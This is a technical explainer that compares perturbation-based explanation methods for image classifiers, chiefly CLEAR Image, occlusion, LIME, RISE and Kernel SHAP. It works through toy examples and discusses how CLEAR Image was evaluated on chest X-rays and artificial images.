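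In the published example, the intercept implies a probability of 0.007 for the contrast image, and the classifier returns about 0. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the contrast image lies far from the rows in the table. But the two would also agree in the haze example, so their agreement can't replace the missing runs. The 17 per cent is best read as the share of X-rays that are overdetermined according to the equation.

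### Patterns that the additive equation misses

The logistic equation allows saturation, but it still adds up the regions' contributions. It fails when the effect of one region reverses depending on another. Suppose that the class holds only when exactly one of two regions is present:

| Region 1 | Region 2 | Classifier | Additive fit | Fit with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
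| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Restoring region 1 raises the probability when region 2 is absent and lowers it by the same amount when region 2 is present. The two effects cancel, so the best additive equation has coefficients of zero and predicts 0.5 everywhere. An interaction term, which multiplies the two inputs, repairs the fit:

logit = −4.6 + 9.2z₁ + 9.2z₂ − 18.4z₁z₂

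This pure case needs at least three regions when the original image is in the class and the contrast image isn't. With only two, the first and last rows are fixed at 0.01 and 0.99, and an additive equation can handle all four ways of filling the middle rows. With three, region 3 might contain the fluid while the border between regions 1 and 2 crosses a rib that the generator has redrawn slightly higher. Replacing both regions or neither leaves the rib whole, but replacing one of them breaks it, and the classifier might respond to the break. Most rows in CLEAR Image's table keep most regions, so the additive equation would probably give regions 1 and 2 positive scores. It would then wrongly predict that replacing both lowers the probability further than replacing one.

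CLEAR Image can include interaction terms, but the published settings for the X-rays and the artificial images left them out. Fifteen regions have 105 possible pairs, far more than a six-term equation can hold. Interactions also make the scores harder to read. In the equation above, region 1 adds 9.2 when region 2 is absent and subtracts 9.2 when it is present, so no single number describes its importance.

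### Coefficients that grow without limit

A second difficulty is that the classifier can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did for the contrast image and the original in White and colleagues' main example. Suppose the probability is 1 with a region and 0 without it. An intercept of −5 and a coefficient of 10 give a total loss of 0.013 over the two rows. Doubling both reduces the loss to 0.00009, and scaling them up further always reduces it more. No best coefficient exists, so the software reports whatever value it had reached when it stopped.

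A row with an intermediate probability prevents this for the regions it involves. For example, swapping regions 4 and 11 gave a probability of 0.43, which the equation can reproduce only with finite coefficients. For other regions, the user can cap the probabilities or penalize large coefficients. The penalty was off in the X-ray settings. Either remedy gives finite scores, but their size then depends partly on the cap or the penalty, so two regions with very large scores are best treated as tied.

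### Fidelity errors

CLEAR Image checks its equation using the fidelity errors of the counterfactual images. For the X-ray in which regions 4 and 11 were swapped, the equation gives 0.44 and the classifier gives 0.43, an error of 0.01. For the preprint's example with four swaps, the equation gives 0.08 and the classifier gives 0.09, again an error of 0.01. If the errors are large, the user can allow more terms or interactions and fit again, but the equation becomes harder to read.

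White and colleagues report low errors on both datasets and take this as evidence that the coefficients are accurate for the regions that matter to the counterfactuals. This conclusion goes a little too far. The errors are measured on the same rows that received extra weight in the fit, which pushed the regression to match them, so combinations left out of the fit would be a harder test. Also, a counterfactual with two swaps tests only the sum of two coefficients. If coefficients of 6 and 6 reproduce the classifier's output, 5 and 7 do so equally well, so the ranking of the two regions has to come from other rows.

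Still, reporting any fidelity error is better than reporting none, because a large one reliably indicates a bad equation, though a small one doesn't prove the equation is good.

### The 2020 results on tables of data

In the first version of CLEAR, which was for tabular data, the fidelity error is the difference between the regression's estimate of how much one feature must change to flip the classification and the actual change required. White and d'Avila Garcez give an example from a diabetes dataset in which a network put a patient's probability of diabetes at 0.69. According to the fitted equation, glucose had to fall by 0.512 on a rescaled axis for the probability to reach 0.5. It actually had to fall by 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

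They then compared CLEAR with LIME on five public datasets, explaining 100 cases from each and repeating the experiment 20 times. The figures are the percentages of these changes that each method's equation estimated with an error below 0.25. For the middle column, the regression also included the flipping points, each with a weight of 10.

| Dataset | CLEAR | CLEAR with flipping points in the fit | LIME |
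|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80 | 80 | 26 |
| Iris | 80 | 99.8 | 30 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 57 | 77 | 20 |
| Credit default | 39 | 55 | 12 |
| Breast cancer | 54 | 81 | 14 |

CLEAR's lead in the first column averages about 42 percentage points. This is the fairer comparison, because in the middle column CLEAR trains on the points it is later tested on. The test still favors CLEAR, because LIME was not designed to estimate flipping points. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge this but argue that an explanation should provide such estimates. CLEAR could also use squared and interaction terms and drew its data from around the decision boundary, so no single difference between the methods explains its lead.

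A surrogate can fit its table well overall by the usual measures and still be wrong near the boundary. On the credit data, LIME's equations had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and agreed with the network's classification in over 94 per cent of cases, but only 12 per cent of the estimated changes were accurate. In one experiment on the income data, CLEAR had an adjusted R² of 0.97 but a fidelity of only 59 per cent.

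The 2020 results don't carry over directly to images. CLEAR Image either keeps a region or replaces it, so its equation doesn't have to estimate how much the region must change, and its fidelity error compares probabilities instead. The 2020 experiments therefore support checking a surrogate at the boundary more than they support the accuracy of CLEAR Image.

### Is the equation causal?

White and colleagues call their regression a causal equation, in which each region is a direct cause of the probability. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* states this claim most fully. It draws on James Woodward's theory of explanation, which requires that changing the supposed cause would change the outcome. An older theory held that one explains an event by deducing it from general laws. In a well-known counterexample, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids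 pregnancy, so one can validly deduce that Jones will too. But the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them.

His test is an ideal intervention, which sets the cause from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The intervention affects the outcome only through that cause and leaves the influence of the other causes unchanged. X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X changes Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

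Swapping regions meets most of these conditions unusually well. The software overwrites the pixels, so no hidden factor decides which regions change, and the classifier stays the same throughout. The regions can also vary independently. As Chockler and colleagues point out, a bank customer who earns more may change in other ways too, but covering a cat's ear in a photograph does not change the pixels of its eye. If swapping region 9 with everything else fixed lowers the probability, region 9 is a cause of that probability in Woodward's sense. An ordinary regression on hospital records would need further assumptions to support such a claim.

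The assumption least likely to hold is that a swap affects the classifier only through the region itself, since the classifier may also react to the seams around it. The causes identified also depend on the contrast image.

The step from the experiment to the equation is less secure. Woodward requires the equation to be at least approximately true, and *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* describes it as containing a complete set of direct causes. An equation limited to six terms can leave out regions that have an effect, and the conclusions about sufficiency drawn from it concern swaps that the software did not make. The causal evidence is in the table of classifier runs, which the equation can summarize incorrectly.

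Calling the regression causal doesn't distinguish CLEAR Image from LIME either. The same paper describes LIME's regression as a causal equation that lacks only counterfactuals. A linear equation fitted to the same swaps would be just as causal wherever it fits well. The logistic form is useful because it fits saturated and overdetermined images better.

A causal equation between regions and output also does not describe how the network computes that output. Two networks that process an image in entirely different ways can return the same probabilities for every swap, and would then get the same equation. In the later study of stroke patients, White and colleagues use the coefficients to choose brain areas but say they are not explaining how the classifier used the features available to it.

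## Occlusion, LIME and RISE on the same example

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP also turn classifier runs into importance scores, but they don't use logistic regression. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real X-ray, so it is hard to tell which method has gone wrong. Mistakes are much easier to spot with a classifier whose formula fits on one line.

### A classifier with three regions

Suppose that an image has three regions, A, B and C. Each is 1 when it shows its original content and 0 when it shows the matching region of the contrast image. The classifier computes

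logit = −5 + 10A + 10B

C does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. In an X-ray, A and B could be two patches of fluid that are each enough for "pleural effusion", and C could be the shoulder.

| Original regions present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −5 | 0.0067 |
| A only | 5 | 0.9933 |
| B only | 5 | 0.9933 |
| A and B | 15 | 0.9999997 |

C can be present or absent in each row, which makes eight images. A correct explanation should give A and B equal credit and C none, and ideally show that either A or B is enough.

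In the calculations below, every method replaces regions with the same contrast image, so the results differ only because the methods choose and summarise combinations of regions differently. In practice, occlusion, LIME and RISE use grey, averaged or black fillings, which add the errors described earlier.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over a photograph and made two maps, showing the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. Occlusion therefore shows what the output depends on, which may differ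 from what a single internal feature responds to.

Later versions usually map the drop in probability instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, gives the formula as

score of patch i = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

Here f is the classifier's output and x is the image. When patches overlap, Klotz and colleagues give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that contain it. Petsiuk and colleagues used this method as a baseline for RISE, moving a 64 × 64 pixel square 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, that makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions, with one classifier run for each. A pixel near the centre lies under 64 squares, while a corner pixel lies under only one.

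With one patch per region, the scores in the example are:

- A: 0.9999997 − 0.9933 = 0.0067
- B: 0.9999997 − 0.9933 = 0.0067
- C: 0.9999997 − 0.9999997 = 0

The order is right, but the scores of A and B are so small that a reader would probably conclude that no region matters much. The order is also fragile, because C would come first if the edge of the patch over it lowered the probability by 0.01.

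If the square is large enough to cover both A and B, the drop is 0.993, so occlusion can find a pair of sufficient regions, but only if they are side by side. Klotz and colleagues describe a similar problem in satellite images, where farmland may fill much of the scene and a smaller patch may not hide enough of it to lower the probability. They expect less trouble with ordinary photographs, where the distinguishing feature, such as a silhouette, often occurs only once.

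Measuring the drop in the logit reveals the saturated regions, as in the earlier example with three equal regions. Covering A lowers the logit by 10, from 15 to 5, and covering C lowers it by 0, which matches the classifier's coefficients for A and C.

### LIME

The LIME software for images works in five steps. Lindl and colleagues list its default settings.

1. Split the image into regions, by default with quickshift.
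2. Make perturbed images, typically 1,000, by switching each region on or off at random. By default, the software paints a region that is off in its own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on each perturbed image.
4. Give each perturbed image a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear equation by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

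For the weights, Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential function of the distance D:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. With ridge regression, the quantity to minimise is

Σ weight · (f − g)² + λ · Σ (coefficient)²

where g is the linear equation's estimate and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The 2016 paper differs from the current software in two ways. Ribeiro and colleagues first selected K regions (10 for photographs) with the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to zero, and then fitted their coefficients by ordinary least squares. They also randomly drew the number of regions to keep before drawing the regions themselves, which is close to the stratified sampling that Rashid and colleagues proposed eight years later to fix the coin-toss version. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception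 network, while Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds with InceptionV3.

The simplest case to calculate gives all eight images of the example the same weight and has no penalty. Every combination then appears equally often, so the coefficient of A is the difference between two averages:

- average output with A present: (0.9933 + 1.0000) / 2 = 0.9967
- average output with A absent: (0.0067 + 0.9933) / 2 = 0.5000
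- coefficient of A: 0.9967 − 0.5000 = 0.4967

B has the same coefficient. The average output is 0.7483 whether C is present or absent, so C gets 0. The intercept is the overall average less half of each coefficient, 0.7483 − 0.4967 = 0.2517. The fitted equation is

probability ≈ 0.25 + 0.50A + 0.50B

LIME's linear equation gives 1.245 for the complete image, which is too high to be a probability. It gives 0.25 for the contrast image, while the classifier returns 0.007. No linear equation can represent two sufficient regions, as proved in the previous section. LIME still ranks the regions correctly, and its scores are about 74 times as large as occlusion's.

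With 1,000 samples spread evenly over the eight images and λ = 1, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients only from 0.497 to 0.495.

The distance weights matter much more. If LIME measures the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between lists of ones and zeros, D² is the number of replaced regions. Each further replacement then multiplies the weight by the same factor, ε = exp(−1/σ²). Restoring A adds 0.0067 to the probability when B is present and 0.9866 when B is absent. Without a ridge penalty, the weighted fit averages these two effects:

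score of A = (0.0067 + 0.9866ε) / (1 + ε)

| Weight factor ε per replaced region | Score of A and B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.497 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0 |

As ε approaches 0, LIME's score approaches occlusion's score of 0.0067. The weights are meant to keep the equation faithful near the original image, but this classifier is saturated there. Images without B reveal the importance of A, but strong weighting gives them almost no influence on the fit. The penalty lowers the score further, from 0.016 to 0.009 with ε = 0.01, λ = 1 and 1,000 samples.

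Klotz and colleagues found the same weakness with satellite images. The predicted class often stays the same unless LIME replaces most of the regions. The few altered images in which the class changes get little weight because they are far from the original. In their farmland example, the classifier still returned 0.38 when most of the pixels were black. LIME then gives all regions nearly equal scores, and its penalty lowers the scores of the important ones.

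### RISE

RISE hides parts of the image with random soft masks, so it needs no segmentation algorithm. Petsiuk and colleagues make the masks as follows for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability p = 0.5, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
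3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. The cell borders then fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by the mask. Pixels under a 1 stay as they are, pixels under a 0 turn black, and those in between become darker.

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking each pixel independently because scattered changes to single pixels can shift a network's output sharply, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. Even the 7 by 7 grid allows 2⁴⁹ masks, about 560 trillion.

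The score of a pixel is an average of the outputs, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

score(pixel) = (1 / (N · p)) · Σ f(image × maskᵢ) · maskᵢ(pixel)

N is the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They acknowledge that this is a lot of computation and that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes. Covert and colleagues show that, apart from the blending of neighbouring cells, the formula gives the mean prediction when the pixel is present. (Their p is the share of cells dropped, not the share kept.)

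In the example, each mask keeps or replaces whole regions, and p is 0.5:

- A: (0.9933 + 1.0000) / 2 = 0.997
- B: (0.9933 + 1.0000) / 2 = 0.997
- C: (0.0067 + 0.9933 + 0.9933 + 1.0000) / 4 = 0.748

RISE also ranks the regions correctly, but it gives 0.748 to a region that the classifier ignores. A pixel with no influence gets the average output over all masks, not zero. A RISE score therefore means little by itself, and only the differences between scores within one map say anything about importance. The differences also depend on how much of the image the masks keep:

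| Share of regions kept, p | Score of A and B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The formula makes the sampling noise larger than necessary because it divides by N · p, the expected number of masks that keep a region, instead of the actual number. With 4,000 masks, the actual number is typically within about 32 of 2,000, which alone makes the score of A vary by about 0.016 between runs. The score can therefore exceed 1, and A and B will come out in random order. Dividing by the actual number would remove nearly all of this noise, because every output with A present lies between 0.993 and 1.

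### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear equation as LIME but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that for n regions, s of which keep their original content, the weight has to be

weight = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the equation to match the classifier exactly on the contrast image and on the complete original. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets no score, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's weights break at least one of these conditions. In the unweighted fit above, for example, the equation gives 1.245 for an image where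 the classifier gives 1.

With three regions, all six remaining combinations get the same weight, 1/3. There is also a direct way to calculate the Shapley values. If A comes back before B, it raises the probability from 0.0067 to 0.9933, a gain of 0.9866. If A comes back after B, the gain is 0.0067. The average is 0.497, the same for B, and C gets 0. The equation is

probability ≈ 0.007 + 0.497A + 0.497B

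These coefficients match those of the unweighted linear fit, but the intercept is lower. They match only because no more than two regions matter. If three regions were each sufficient, the unweighted fit would give each about 0.25 and Kernel SHAP about 0.33. The earlier preprint *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between Shapley weights and LIME's weights strongly affects how a regression divides non-linear effects among the features.

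The Shapley weights favour images that keep very few regions or nearly all of them. With 15 regions, an image that keeps or lacks only one region has about 1,700 times the weight of an image that keeps seven. LIME favours images close to the original, and CLEAR Image's table contains only such images when there are many regions. Kernel SHAP is therefore the only one of the three that systematically gives weight to images with a single original region, which test sufficiency. An exact calculation for 15 regions needs all 32,768 combinations, so users normally draw a sample.

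### How the methods are related

For independent masks, there is an exact link between RISE and the linear fit. Let p be the share of regions kept. The average output is a mixture of the outputs with and without region A:

mean output = p · (mean with A) + (1 − p) · (mean without A)

Subtracting this from the mean with A gives

(mean with A) − (mean output) = (1 − p) · [ (mean with A) − (mean without A) ]

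The mean with A is A's RISE score. With independent masks, the bracket is A's coefficient in the unweighted linear fit. Hence

RISE score = mean output + (1 − p) · linear coefficient

With p = 0.5, this gives 0.748 + 0.5 × 0.497 = 0.997 for A and 0.748 + 0 = 0.748 for C. RISE and an unweighted linear regression on the same masks therefore rank the regions identically, apart from sampling noise. If LIME and RISE rank the regions of a photograph differently, the cause must be the weights, the penalty, the shape of the masks, the filling or chance. RISE's real masks are soft, and nearby pixels share cells, so the identity holds only approximately for single pixels.

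LIME's distance weights, when they shrink by a factor of ε for each replaced region, have the same effect as drawing masks that keep each region independently with probability 1 / (1 + ε). This probability is 0.5 for ε = 1 and about 0.91 for ε = 0.1. Narrowing LIME's kernel therefore has the same effect as using RISE masks that keep more of the image, and occlusion is the extreme case in which almost everything stays.

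These links show why the scores differ so much. Occlusion does not fit an equation, but its scores can be turned into one that subtracts the measured drop for each missing region. The table gives the predictions of all four equations for the example.

| Original regions present | Classifier | Occlusion drops | Unweighted linear fit | Kernel SHAP | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.252 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
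| A only | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.748 | 0.503 | 0.993 |
| B only | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.748 | 0.503 | 0.993 |
| A and B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.245 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The absolute errors of each linear equation add up to 0.98. Occlusion's error is all on the contrast image. Kernel SHAP is right for the two complete images and wrong by 0.49 for each single region. The unweighted fit is wrong by 0.245 in every row. The weights only change how the error is distributed, because a linear equation must give A the same effect whether or not B is present, and in this classifier A's effect differs by 0.98 between those two cases.

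Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this point in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that eight explanation methods, including occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP, all fit a simple model to the classifier over a neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function. These three share a linear model and a squared-error loss. LIME's neighbourhood comes from its distance weights and Kernel SHAP's from the Shapley weights, while occlusion uses only images with one feature removed and fits the drop in the output. Han and colleagues tested the theory on two tabular datasets, about life expectancy and credit, by comparing standard implementations with their own versions on 100 cases per dataset. The matching pairs gave nearly the same scores. RISE is not among the eight, but the identity above connects it to the linear fit.

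They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a simple model fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of that type can achieve. In the example, that smallest error for a linear equation is 0.98 / 4 = 0.245. The best explanation is therefore defined only for a given neighbourhood. Occlusion suits a user who wants to know what happens when one region changes, and regression suits one who wants a summary over many combinations.

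In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, the methods in this example remove features in the same way and explain the same output. They differ only in which combinations of features they remove and how they summarize the results. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and name five choices that determine a score. The three that matter here are the meaning of absence, the reference that a feature is compared with, and the distribution of perturbed inputs. A contrast image is one choice of reference. The other two choices, an integration path and a rule for passing relevance back through the network, concern methods that use the network's internals. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method is free of such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between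 different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The logistic fit, and why the example favours it

A logistic regression recovers the example classifier exactly. Its coefficients follow from the logits:

- with neither region the logit is −5, so the intercept is −5
- with A alone the logit is 5, so the coefficient of A is 5 − (−5) = 10
- with B alone the logit is 5, so the coefficient of B is 10
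- with both, −5 + 10 + 10 = 15, which matches the classifier
- C changes nothing, so its coefficient is 0

CLEAR Image would identify A and B as each sufficient, since a logit of 5 is above its threshold of 4.6. It would also classify the image as overdetermined, list the image with both regions swapped as a counterfactual, and report a fidelity error of 0. No other method in the example gives all of these results.

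The comparison is unfair, though, because the example classifier is itself a logistic equation. Han and colleagues propose a minimum test for explanation methods, called model recovery, which requires a method to return the classifier itself when the classifier has the same form as the surrogate. The logistic fit passes this test here, but that is no evidence that it would fit a neural network. If the classifier were 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.2B, the linear fit would be exact. The logistic fit would return about 0.12, 0.28 and 0.52 when neither, one or both of A and B are 1, while the classifier returns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These errors are about 0.02, compared with 0.245 for the linear fit in the original example, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle of its range.

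There is some reason to expect a logistic curve in real classifiers. The network of Zeiler and Fergus, like most image classifiers, ends in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, that layer computes exactly the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so the curve is correct. But the network's earlier layers don't guarantee that the regions' effects add up on the logit scale.

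The other methods can also recover the classifier if they use logits instead of probabilities. Occlusion, the linear fit and Kernel SHAP then give 10, 10 and 0. RISE gives 10, 10 and 5, each of which still includes the average output of 5. If the classifier rounds its probabilities to two decimals, these methods need the cap on probabilities mentioned earlier, but the logistic fit does not. It returns roughly −4.6 + 9.2A + 9.2B, which is close to the true classifier but puts A and B almost exactly on the threshold for sufficiency.

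### The methods side by side

The table gives common settings, most of which users can change. It leaves out the time needed to train a generator, which CLEAR Image requires unless a suitable contrast image already exists.

| | Occlusion | LIME | RISE | Kernel SHAP | CLEAR Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | Sliding square | Superpixels from quickshift | 7 × 7 soft cells, shifted at random | Any split | Areas that differ from the contrast image, plus Felzenszwalb regions |
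| Fill | Grey | Average colour of the region | Black | A reference chosen by the user | Contrast image |
| Sampling | One patch at a time | Random on/off combinations | Random masks | All combinations, or a weighted sample | All combinations of one to four regions |
| Summary | Drop in output | Weighted linear regression | Average output while the pixel is visible | Linear regression with Shapley weights | Logistic regression |
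| Classifier runs | 441 with a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 | About 1,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 | 32,768 for 15 regions if exact | 1,940 for 15 regions |
| Meaning of a score | Probability lost when only this patch changes | Change in probability according to a linear equation | Average probability when the pixel is visible | Share of the difference between image and reference | Change in the logit |
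| Scores of A, B and C | 0.007, 0.007, 0 | 0.497, 0.497, 0 (unweighted) | 0.997, 0.997, 0.748 | 0.497, 0.497, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Reports its own error | No | Can report how well the equation fits its samples | No | Later versions estimate sampling error | Yes, at the counterfactual images |

The last row mixes two kinds of error. Sampling error is how much the scores would change with a new random draw. Misfit is how far the equation would still be from the classifier even with unlimited samples. In the example, the linear fit has a misfit of 0.245 in every row, however many images the user draws.

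*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that the software can estimate the equation's faithfulness on the samples and show it to the user. Han and colleagues add that faithfulness should be measured on perturbed images that were not used in the fit. To their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not set any aside, so the equation can overfit a small sample. CLEAR Image's fidelity errors also measure misfit and have the same weakness.

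*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) presents ways to estimate the uncertainty of Kernel SHAP's scores and to detect when the sampling has converged. Both concern sampling error. An analyst could eliminate that error in the example and still have an equation that gives 0.503 for an image with a probability of 0.993. Kernel SHAP's exact match on the complete image does not help either, because the method forces that match.

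### What newer variants change

Most recent work changes only one row of the table. LILI changes LIME's fill by using an inpainting network. XAI-CLIP changes the regions by perturbing only the relevant organ. Alzubaidi and colleagues designed XAI-CLIP because ordinary perturbation methods can use hundreds of runs for a single explanation, many of which perturb parts of the scan outside any structure of interest.

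Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, change both the sampling and the summary. Earlier search methods built a ranking greedily, adding at each step the region that raised the output most. With 64 regions, a complete ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs, and the search can miss regions that matter only together. Gu and colleagues propose two remedies:

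- CoPAIR first merges the regions into larger groups, tests each group alone and the best groups in pairs, and starts the greedy search from the winner.
- TRACE looks directly for the best set of k regions. It draws random sets of that size, runs the classifier on each, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely in the next round. It can return the set without scoring individual regions.

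TRACE scores a set of regions by its sufficiency, which is the output when only those regions remain. Users can add necessity, which is 1 minus the output when those regions are missing. In the example, A and B together have a sufficiency of 1.000 and A and C have 0.993, so a small artefact could make TRACE choose the irrelevant C over B. Their necessities are 0.993 and 0.007, so weighting both measures equally widens the gap to 0.997 against 0.500. Gu and colleagues used sufficiency alone in their main experiments, which halves the number of runs but removes this protection against artefacts.

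*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) covers the last row of the table. Its procedure works with any black-box attribution method, including occlusion and RISE. It makes many copies of the image with random noise added, runs the attribution method on each copy and marks the pixels whose scores are in the top K per cent. If a pixel has the same status in a large enough share of the copies, the procedure certifies it as important or unimportant, and otherwise it abstains. The certificate guarantees, with high probability, that the averaged result for a certified pixel stays the same under any change to the image below a calculated size.

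This adds a measure of stability that none of the five methods in the table has, but explaining 100 noisy copies with 8,000 RISE masks each would take 800,000 classifier runs. A certificate also doesn't measure misfit. Occlusion would give A and B scores of about 0.007 on every slightly noisy copy of the example image, so the procedure could certify both regions as important without showing that either one alone is enough.

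Anyone choosing among these methods by published results should also check which network the results came from. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods, including occlusion, LIME and RISE, on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to vision transformers.

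## How well the rankings match annotated images and the classifier

One way to check a ranking of regions is to have an expert mark the evidence on the image and see whether the top regions cover the marks. Another is to remove the top regions and see whether the classifier's output changes. A correct explanation can fail the first check if the classifier uses evidence the expert didn't mark, such as the road in an image of a car. Agreement with an expert therefore supports an explanation only if the classifier uses the same evidence as the expert.

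White and colleagues tested CLEAR Image mainly against marked images. Their fidelity errors do involve the classifier, but they check only the fitted equation.

### The images and the competing methods

White and colleagues used 100 artificial images and 95 chest X-rays. For each dataset they adapted two existing convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. DenseNet-121 classified 98.8 per cent of the validation X-rays correctly, and VGG-16 classified 97.5 per cent correctly.

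The team wrote the rule that determines the labels of the artificial images, so it knew the evidence in advance. The rule requires a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse, and the concentric circles in every image are irrelevant. A classifier that labels these images correctly has to respond to the relevant shapes in some way, so the marks and the classifier's evidence should nearly coincide. The two may still differ in how much weight each shape gets. If an image has both the triangle and the thin-lined ellipse, the classifier may depend almost entirely on the triangle. An explanation that gave the ellipse little credit would then be right about the classifier but score lower against the marks.

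For the X-rays, one hospital doctor marked the fluid. Marks from a second doctor would have shown how much two doctors disagree, and so how closely we can expect a map to match their marks.

The competitors were three established methods:

- Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late network layer by their gradients.
- Extremal Perturbations (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), which uses gradients to find the smooth mask of a fixed area that affects the output most. White and colleagues faded the masked parts to black, tried four areas between 2.5 and 20 per cent of the image, and added up the masks.
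- LIME with quickshift regions.

Of the competing methods, only LIME works without access to the network's internals, as CLEAR Image does. White and colleagues kept the default settings except for a few changes that they say helped the competing methods.

### A pointing game with 49 squares

In an ordinary pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the target. White and colleagues had to adapt the game because their images often have several targets and CLEAR Image gives every pixel in a region the same score, so its maps have no single highest pixel.

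1. Divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, each about 37 pixels wide on a 256-pixel X-ray, and note which squares contain part of each target.
2. Give each square the average importance score of its pixels.
3. Go through the squares from the highest average to the lowest. A square that contains a target is a hit, and any other square is a miss.
4. Stop as soon as every target has at least one hit.
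5. Divide the number of hits by the number of hits and misses.

Suppose an X-ray shows fluid at the bottom of both lungs, which makes two targets. If the four highest-ranked squares fall on left fluid, left fluid, a rib and right fluid, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the map ranks the right lung so low that its fluid first appears twelfth, after two hits on the left and nine misses, the score is 3/12 = 0.25. A map therefore scores much lower if it overlooks one target.

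With a single target, the game ends at the first hit, so the score is 1 if the highest-ranked square hits the target, 0.5 if the second does and 0.33 if the third does. A random ranking would score about 0.09 on average for a target that fills one square, and more for a larger target.

The grid is coarse, so a square counts as a hit even if only one corner contains a little fluid. Several squares inside one large region have the same average, so their order is arbitrary.

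### Intersection over union

The second measure is intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard coefficient from the malaria study. It is the area where the targets and the map's salient pixels overlap, divided by their combined area. A pixel is salient if its score is above a cut-off, which differs between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, White and colleagues set the cut-off at the 70th percentile of the map's scores, so about 30 per cent of the image is salient. If the fluid covers 6 per cent of the image, the IoU can then be at most 6/30 = 0.2, even if the map ranks all the fluid highest. In the journal version, the cut-off is 70 per cent of the map's maximum score, so the salient area can be any size.

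The later definition suits region maps better but leaves out moderately important regions. In the earlier overdetermined X-ray, region 9 had a coefficient of 11.7. If the map shows the coefficients unscaled, the cut-off is 8.2, and a region with a coefficient of 5 is excluded, although restoring it could raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

White and colleagues chose a 70 per cent cut-off because it gave fairly high IoU scores for all the methods. They also tried other cut-offs in steps of 10 per cent. CLEAR Image had the highest IoU at all four cut-offs they compared, so the choice of cut-off does not explain its lead.

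They acknowledge a weakness of IoU. A map that covers one large target but misses several small ones can score well, even if the small ones mattered to the classification. The pointing game detects this error, so they consider the two measures together a good indication.

### The reported leads

CLEAR Image did better than all three competitors on both datasets. In the pointing game, it led them by an average of 31 per cent on the artificial images and 27 per cent on the X-rays. Its lead over the closest competitor must be smaller than these averages unless all three scored the same. It is also unclear whether the figures are percentage points or relative increases. If the competitors averaged 0.50 on the X-rays, a 27 per cent lead would put CLEAR Image at 0.77 in percentage points, or 0.64 as a relative increase.

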